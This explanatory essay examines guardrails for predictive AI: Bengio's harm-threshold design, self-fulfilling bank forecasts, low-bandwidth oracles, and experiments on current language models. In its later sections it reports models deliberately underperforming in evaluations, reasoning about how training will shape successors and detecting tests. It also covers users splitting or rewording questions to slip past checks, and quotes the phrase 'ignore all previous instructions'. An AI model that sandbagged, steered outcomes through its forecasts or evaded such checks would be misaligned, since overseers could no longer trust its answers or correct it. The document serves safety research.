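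Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where a refusal carries its own risks. An answer that makes H less likely passes automatically, but the calculation leaves out harms other than H.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) stress in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that blocking more answers may withhold a warning, a remedy, or information that would reveal a flaw in the policy itself. For instance, a hospital laboratory might need to know whether X, Y and Z yield a toxin so that it can prepare an antidote. If H covers only the production of the toxin, the guardrail does not account for patients who go untreated.

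### Errors that both instances share

The check cannot use the virtual sandbox's assumption that nobody reads the answer, because it has to forecast what happens when people do. Its estimates also affect the world, because they determine which answers people see. When the system withholds an answer, nobody learns whether releasing it would have done harm, so some mistakes stay hidden.

A second instance is less independent than it sounds, because it is the same trained predictor answering a different question. Suppose a newspaper has always published 0.854 for banks of a certain kind, and 85.4 percent of them have failed, but they would fail with probability 0.10 if nobody read a forecast. A predictor whose causal model leaves out depositors' reactions will treat these banks as weak and answer the no-effect query with 0.854. The check uses the same model, so it estimates the same risk with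 and without publication, giving a Δ of zero when the correct value is about 4. The system therefore releases the forecast, and a bank of this kind will probably fail.

When the stakes are high, the 2025 proposal suggests guarding a Scientist AI with another instance of the same framework. This helps most if developers train the second instance separately, with different data or a different prior, because an instance with the same parameters would repeat the first one's mistakes.

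Bengio and colleagues reply that an honest predictor's uncertainty should make the guardrail more cautious. Suppose the predictor gives equal weight to a model in which depositors react and one in which they do not. Its answer to the no-effect query is 0.477, halfway between the two models' answers of 0.10 and 0.854. It predicts that publishing this number would raise the risk to 0.663, so Δ is about 0.77. The guardrail would block the forecast at a threshold of 0.5 but not at a threshold of 1, even though Δ is 2.09 in the model with reactions.

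The 2025 proposal recommends a stricter threshold when the estimated probability of harm is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues have in mind errors caused by limited computation, but the same caution would help here. A guardrail that relied on whichever of the two models gave the higher probability of harm would withhold the forecast under either threshold.

The 2026 design also requires developers to devote a minimum share of training to questions about harm, so that mistakes on them raise the training loss. This helps against a hidden process that deliberately understates harm, but not against the mistake about depositors, which comes from missing data.

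Users may also try to manipulate the check. LawZero expects familiar tricks to be much less effective, because the system receives a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" only as a record that somebody wrote those words. LawZero says this needs more study, and the 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial questions.

### Harmless answers that add up

A user who cannot learn whether the whole recipe works might ask about each step separately. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and each of ten answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.4 above the level after the previous answer. The guardrail releases all ten, and the risk rises from 1 percent to about 36 percent.

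Bengio and colleagues set a second limit on the harm from all released answers together, and note that checking each answer separately does not guarantee that this limit is met. One remedy is to treat the overall limit as a budget shared among the answers. If ten answers may together raise the log-odds by 1, each may raise them by 0.1. Bengio and colleagues leave open when such a budget should reset. A separate budget for each user would fail if several users pooled their answers.

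Rewording a question can also defeat the check, because the check on one answer takes the system's treatment of all other questions as given. If the system is going to answer one wording of the toxin question, answering another wording adds no risk, and vice versa. Both answers could then pass, as with the two firms that were each about to publish 0.854.

### Who defines the harm

The calculation depends on H, which Bengio and colleagues say people should choose. They call the choice very difficult and do not try to settle it. Designers can describe H in ordinary language, and the predictor can allow for several readings of the description. If one reading has a probability of 0.20 and the answer would certainly cause harm under it, that reading alone adds 0.20 to the risk. The 2025 version is stricter because it estimates the probability that an output violates *at least one* plausible reading.

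They also argue that H need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. Loopholes in a definition are most dangerous when training rewards a system for finding them, and the predictor's training does not use H as a goal. This argument is weaker if the guardrail screens the actions of a separate AI agent, which may have learned to look for loopholes.

Whether an answer counts as harmful depends on how harm is defined, even when the list of bad outcomes is clear. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal from counterfactual accounts of harm. A decision harms a person on a causal account if it is a cause of the harm, and on a counterfactual account if she would have been better off without the decision. The guardrail is closer to the counterfactual account. Suppose the user could probably confirm the recipe elsewhere, so that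 the risk is 29 percent without the answer and 30 percent with it. Δ is then only 0.05, so the system answers, even if the user goes on to rely on that answer.

Automatic checks also cannot perfectly enforce some definitions of forbidden output. Amer and colleagues prove that if a system can output any text, a program can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if an algorithm can decide what is forbidden. No algorithm can decide this for a rule about what arbitrary computer code will do when run, and using a language model as the guard does not help. For such rules, they recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the conditions of use and the kind of attacker that the rate assumes.

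The theorem doesn't apply to a probability rounded to two decimal places, because there are only 101 possible outputs. But the Scientist AI can also return a written explanation, and the formula for Δ covers only the probability. An explanation of why X, Y and Z produce the toxin could be far more dangerous than "55 percent", so it would need a separate check.

### Restricting the answer to a short list

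Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed random erasure and a simpler safeguard in the same paper. The simpler one, a low-bandwidth design, restricts the predictor to a list of answers that people have judged safe in advance. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or it might include every message shorter than the shortest one that could manipulate a reader.

In this design, people always read the answer, and the predictor's score depends on what happens next. The predictor might name the company whose shares will do best next week. It would score 1 if that company comes first and 0 if it comes last. The design can also handle questions whose answers are hard to judge. For example, to find a promising research project, people could fund both the predictor's choice and a random alternative, then score the predictor on how much better its choice turned out.

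The list also includes a blank answer, which serves as a baseline much like "no prediction". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which the same answer is best whether people receive a blank or the predictor's choice. The bank question does not meet this condition. Suppose the list contains only the blank, 0.10 and 0.90. If people receive a blank, 0.10 is the better forecast, but if they read the forecast, both numbers have the same expected squared error, about 0.108. The predictor cannot use two numbers to persuade an engineer of anything, but its choice between them can still decide whether the bank survives.

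Limiting the predictor to a short list of allowed answers does not help when the user's question already contains the recipe for a toxin, because "yes" may be as dangerous as "55 percent". The short list protects against a predictor that manipulates its readers, whereas the guardrail is also meant to stop honest answers that do harm. However, the short list does not depend on an AI's forecast of harm, so an error shared by two instances of the AI cannot defeat it.

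Safe answers can also become dangerous when combined. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but need 10 bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities. If they get half the answer from each of two predictors, the halves could form a dangerous message that neither predictor could have sent alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to verify and score one half before asking for the other, which limits the method to questions whose parts people can check one at a time.

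## What experiments on present models show

The designs described so far depend on how a trained predictor would behave. Bengio and colleagues report no results from a trained Scientist AI in their 2026 paper, and LawZero's announcement of the paper only proposes experiments. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the predictor could learn from the same raw data as today's language models, labelled differently, and could reuse most of the existing tools. Present models are therefore a reasonable place to look for difficulties. But their developers trained most of them to imitate text and then to earn rewards, so their failures and successes may not carry over to a predictor trained as Bengio proposes.

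### Learners that find their own influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small tests of whether a learner exploits the effects of its own outputs. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error in the next round, so it reduces total error over time if that variance is above 0.25.

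The second test is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by 1. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set their programs to count only the current reward, so a program that works as intended should defect.

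Learners under ordinary training almost never exploited the delayed benefit in either test. Learners under population-based training often did, especially when there were many of them and selection was frequent. This method regularly replaces the parameters of the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth's. Each learner still adjusted only to the current round, but selection favoured those whose earlier moves had made that round easier. Hubinger's warning about population-based training, in the discussion of Dai's post on erasure, is therefore correct for at least these simple cases.

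Cooperation also persisted without selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and in three of five runs the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It mostly repeated its previous move, so in its records cooperation usually followed cooperation and earned 0, while defection usually followed defection and earned −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting, although the program did not plan ahead.

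To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each moved on before it could benefit from its own influence. This brought the bad behaviour close to normal levels in both tests, though with ten learners and very frequent selection, some still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Rotation did not work well in a larger simulation, where a program's news recommendations changed both the readers' interests and who kept visiting. There, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also shifted the readers further. The extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than about 60 percent accurate, so a weak system's passing such a test provides little assurance about a stronger one.

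These results support the rule that consequence invariance must apply to the choice between saved versions of a predictor as well as to the training objective. A fixed dataset would also prevent the Q-learning failure within a single training run, because the predictor's answers would not affect the cases it trains on next. Rotation is harder to apply to public forecasts, since they all reach the same public.

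The learners in the 2020 tests were tiny, and no one seems to have since run a comparable test on a language model that makes forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a model could exploit its influence without any training signal that passes through the outcome, by searching possible predictions for the one with the best expected score. Developers might build in such a search, or the model might learn it. The 2020 tests cannot detect this, because most of their learners had only one or two numbers to adjust.

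### Assumptions that conflict with what a model knows

A no-effect query is useful only if the predictor reasons from the stated assumption. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave language models a premise and asked whether one event causes another. Guessing would be right half the time. When the premise agreed with what the models already knew, GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90 percent of the questions correctly. When the premise added new information, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 percent.

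Accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the premise contradicted the models' knowledge. In one example, the model had to suppose that heavy rain makes deserts expand and say whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. The answers sometimes followed the premise and sometimes the stored facts. Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples, which raised its accuracy to about 90 percent for premises that added information but helped only slightly when the premise contradicted its knowledge.

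The wording of a no-effect assumption may therefore matter practically as well as logically. "A random device will delete this answer" adds a fact about the future without contradicting anything in the training data, while "Suppose that no AI predictors exist" contradicts much of it. If the pattern in these experiments holds for forecasts, a model will follow the first assumption more reliably.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, tested longer answers. They asked six models 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become common. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer supported its causal steps and covered the points that a good answer to that question should address. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100 and the worst scored 52.0. Depending on the model, 15 to 39 percent of the answers that scored below 60 drifted away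 from the premise, and 49 to 70 percent were missing a causal step.

All six models supported their causal steps less well on history and society than on science and engineering. GPT-5.5's score for this part fell from 73 to 57. Questions about depositors, voters and investors belong to the harder group.

These scores measure how well a model explains an imaginary world, not whether its probabilities are right, so an accurate forecaster that writes essays with little detail would score badly. The judge also comes from the same company as the winning model. The judge's scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human judges, compared with 0.94 between humans. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

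In the experiment closest to a no-effect query, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026, *Simulated Ignorance Fails*) told nine models to forecast as if they knew only what people could have known before 2023. The 477 questions came from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes of 201 questions were known before the models' training data ended. The other 276 outcomes came later, so the models really did not know them. If the instruction worked, forecasts should have been about equally good in both groups.

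The instruction removed only 48 percent of the models' advantage on the outcomes they could have seen. It worked best for business questions, where it removed 91 percent, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33 percent.

The second group of questions might have been harder. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024, a period covered by DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but not by GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's mean squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. This suggests most of the gap came from leaked knowledge.

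Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the leak. About 98 or 99 percent of the explanations did not mention later events, yet the forecasts still reflected them. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later events in slightly fewer explanations but had a larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others. Someone who checks a no-effect answer by reading its explanation could be misled in the same way.

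The regulator, by contrast, asks the predictor to use everything it knows about the bank and to change only what follows from the forecast. This might be easier than pretending not to know who won an election. Still, the experiment shows that an instruction can change a model's explanation more than its forecast.

### Whether forecasts agree with one another

No outcome tests a no-effect answer once people have read it, so it is tempting to check instead whether the predictor's answers agree with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured this with ten rules of probability. For each rule, they put logically related questions to a model separately and calculated how much a trader could be certain to win by betting against its answers. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to the event not happening, the guaranteed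 profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is zero when p + q = 1. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues used for a violation. For 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.06, even though both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, because the measure gives more weight to errors near certainty.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke this simple rule on more than half of the question pairs. Two other rules matter more for no-effect queries:

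- The probability that nobody reads the answer, times the probability of failure if nobody reads it, should equal the probability of both together. On rules of this form, o1-mini failed 41 percent of the checks based on prediction-market questions and 66 percent of those based on news articles.
- The overall probability of failure should equal the average of the answers for the read and unread worlds, weighted by how likely each world is. Here o1-mini failed 47 and 45 percent of the checks.

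The models that broke the first of these rules less also forecast better, with correlations of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the second rule, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. A different measure of inconsistency gave 0.77 and 0.06, so the relationship is at best unreliable. Paleka and colleagues add that they tested few models, and that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent.

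Researchers also tried to make a small model more consistent by adjusting its answers to related questions until no trader could profit from inconsistencies between them. This improved the model's consistency on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering 0.5 to every question.

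Newer models still contradict themselves. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 access to news searches and tested it on 1,587 questions from the middle of 2026. The average squared violation for an event and its opposite was 0.047, as if each pair of probabilities missed a total of 1 by about 0.22. Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a group of related questions and revise the forecasts together. They compared it with simpler methods:

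| Method | Change in mean squared error | Change in violations where probabilities should sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that revises related forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mathematical adjustment to consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model that revises related forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistency and accuracy can therefore improve together. However, the forecasts in the last row are perfectly consistent but less accurate, which is unsurprising given the earlier example of two coherent models of the same bank.

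The trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3 to 2.7 percent when it could not see GPT-5.1's reasoning. This fits what Bengio and colleagues expect in their Scientist AI design. They think a neural network's direct answers, like fast human intuition, may be incoherent, so they want a second component to propose explanations that the predictor can average over. *Revealed Rationality (2026)* lists other studies in which training made language models' probabilities more coherent. None of this shows that answers about an unread forecast would be correct.

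*LLM-as-a-Prophet (2025)* found more favourable results, with most models doing very well on two simple checks. The first tested whether their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes fitted together. The second tested whether, for instance, they rated a bitcoin price above $220,000 as no more likely than one above $200,000. The compared outcomes belonged to the same event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately, which may explain much of the difference. If so, the regulator should ask about the read and unread worlds in one query. That would probably reduce contradictions, though a model could also make the two answers fit without improving either.

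Asking many copies of one model is a poor substitute for a second opinion. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets (2026)*, a market of 1,000 agents that run the same model contains about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. If every pair of forecasts is equally correlated, the correlation is about 0.71. Agents based on different models were much less alike. A regulator who asks 1,000 copies what would happen if their output had no effect may therefore see close agreement on a wrong answer.

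### Models that consider what their outputs will do

The sandboxing argument assumes that the predictor answers the present question without regard to later ones, but some current models consider the later effects of their actions. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally wrote that its actions might become training data and so shape later models. For example, it reasoned that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. The transcripts came from standard tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems. The testers had not prompted this reasoning, and the tasks did not mention training.

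Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. The same reasoning could help a model with bad goals keep them by behaving well during training. Their best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, where the model learned to think about how its developers would score it.

OpenAI describes similar reasoning in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. In one group of its examples, all from reinforcement learning, the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another. In others, it asked the developers to leave an output out of training or to give its own attempt a negative reward.

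This complicates random erasure, where only the unread answers train the predictor. An update-aware predictor could therefore take "this answer will be erased" to mean "this answer will shape my successors", and might give up some accuracy on the present question to influence them. The Scientist AI design avoids this form of influence within a training run, because its answers to users do not train it.

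Højmark and Newman say that GLM-5.3 took such considerations into account when deciding how to act, but they do not report measuring any effect on forecasts. Evidence on another kind of preference suggests caution in assuming such an effect. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered language models, in return for better work, outcomes that the models had ranked highly. They conclude that coherent preferences in a series of choices are not evidence that a model will act on those preferences elsewhere. So a model might say it would prefer a bank to survive and still give an honest probability of failure.

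In other tests, models did act on later consequences. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately underperformed in an evaluation to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that testers wrote into its instructions strongly affected how often it deceived them. These results show that a capable model can choose an answer for its effects, but not that a predictor without a long-term goal would develop one.

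A model may also disbelieve the situation described to it. In a separate post, OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how its developers are testing or training it "metagaming". By the end of one period of reinforcement learning, this reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A model that recognises a test can still misjudge it, for instance by noticing that the test concerns safety but wrongly concluding that it will be rewarded for following every instruction.

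A model could easily take the statement "Nobody will read this answer" as part of a test. If it treats the statement as false, it may tailor its answer to the readers or score it expects. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a predictor would look for a strange explanation of why people ignored its output, and a test would be a more ordinary explanation. The Scientist AI is meant to treat the assumption as part of the question, but only tests on a trained version could show that it does.

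### What a direct test would measure

No published experiment seems to have asked a current language model to forecast what would happen if its answer were deleted, and then compared the forecasts with the outcomes of real or simulated deletions. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with simulated banks, because the experimenters would know the correct answers.

They could create two groups of banks that both fail with probability 0.10 when nobody reads a forecast. In one group, depositors ignore forecasts. In the other, they react so strongly that 85.4 percent of the banks fail after a newspaper prints 0.854. The model would see past records of both groups, including some forecasts that a random device had deleted. Asked about a new bank whose forecast the device will delete, it should answer 0.10 for either group. If it answers a for the second group, the influence that remains is

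(a − 0.10) / (0.854 − 0.10).

A result of 0 means the model fully applied the assumption, and 1 means the model ignored it. An answer of 0.30 would give about 0.27. The experimenters could then remove the deleted cases from the records to see whether the model becomes less certain, as it should, or gives a confident guess.

Experimenters could also vary the cause of the deletion. In the earlier example with emergencies, the correct answer is about 0.55 given that officials or a fault deleted the forecast, and 0.10 given that a random device did. A model that gives the same number in both cases has not distinguished between the causes.

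Testing how incentives affect forecasts would require training. Experimenters could score one copy of a model on its published forecasts and another only on its deleted ones. If the first copy moved towards 0.032 or 0.968, the forecasts with the best expected scores for the ordinary bank, it would have learned to exploit its influence. The experimenters could then ask both copies no-effect queries to see whether the habit carries over. They could also give a model a goal that the bank's failure would help or hinder, and tell it in some cases that its answer will be used for training. Neither the goal nor the information about training should change its estimate for a world where nobody reads the answer.

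A model might recognise the simulation and behave differently with real depositors. Forecasting websites could check for this by withholding a random tenth of an AI's forecasts until the outcomes are known. About 1,700 questions would yield the 170 withheld forecasts needed to tell 0.10 from 0.146, if the events were similar and independent.
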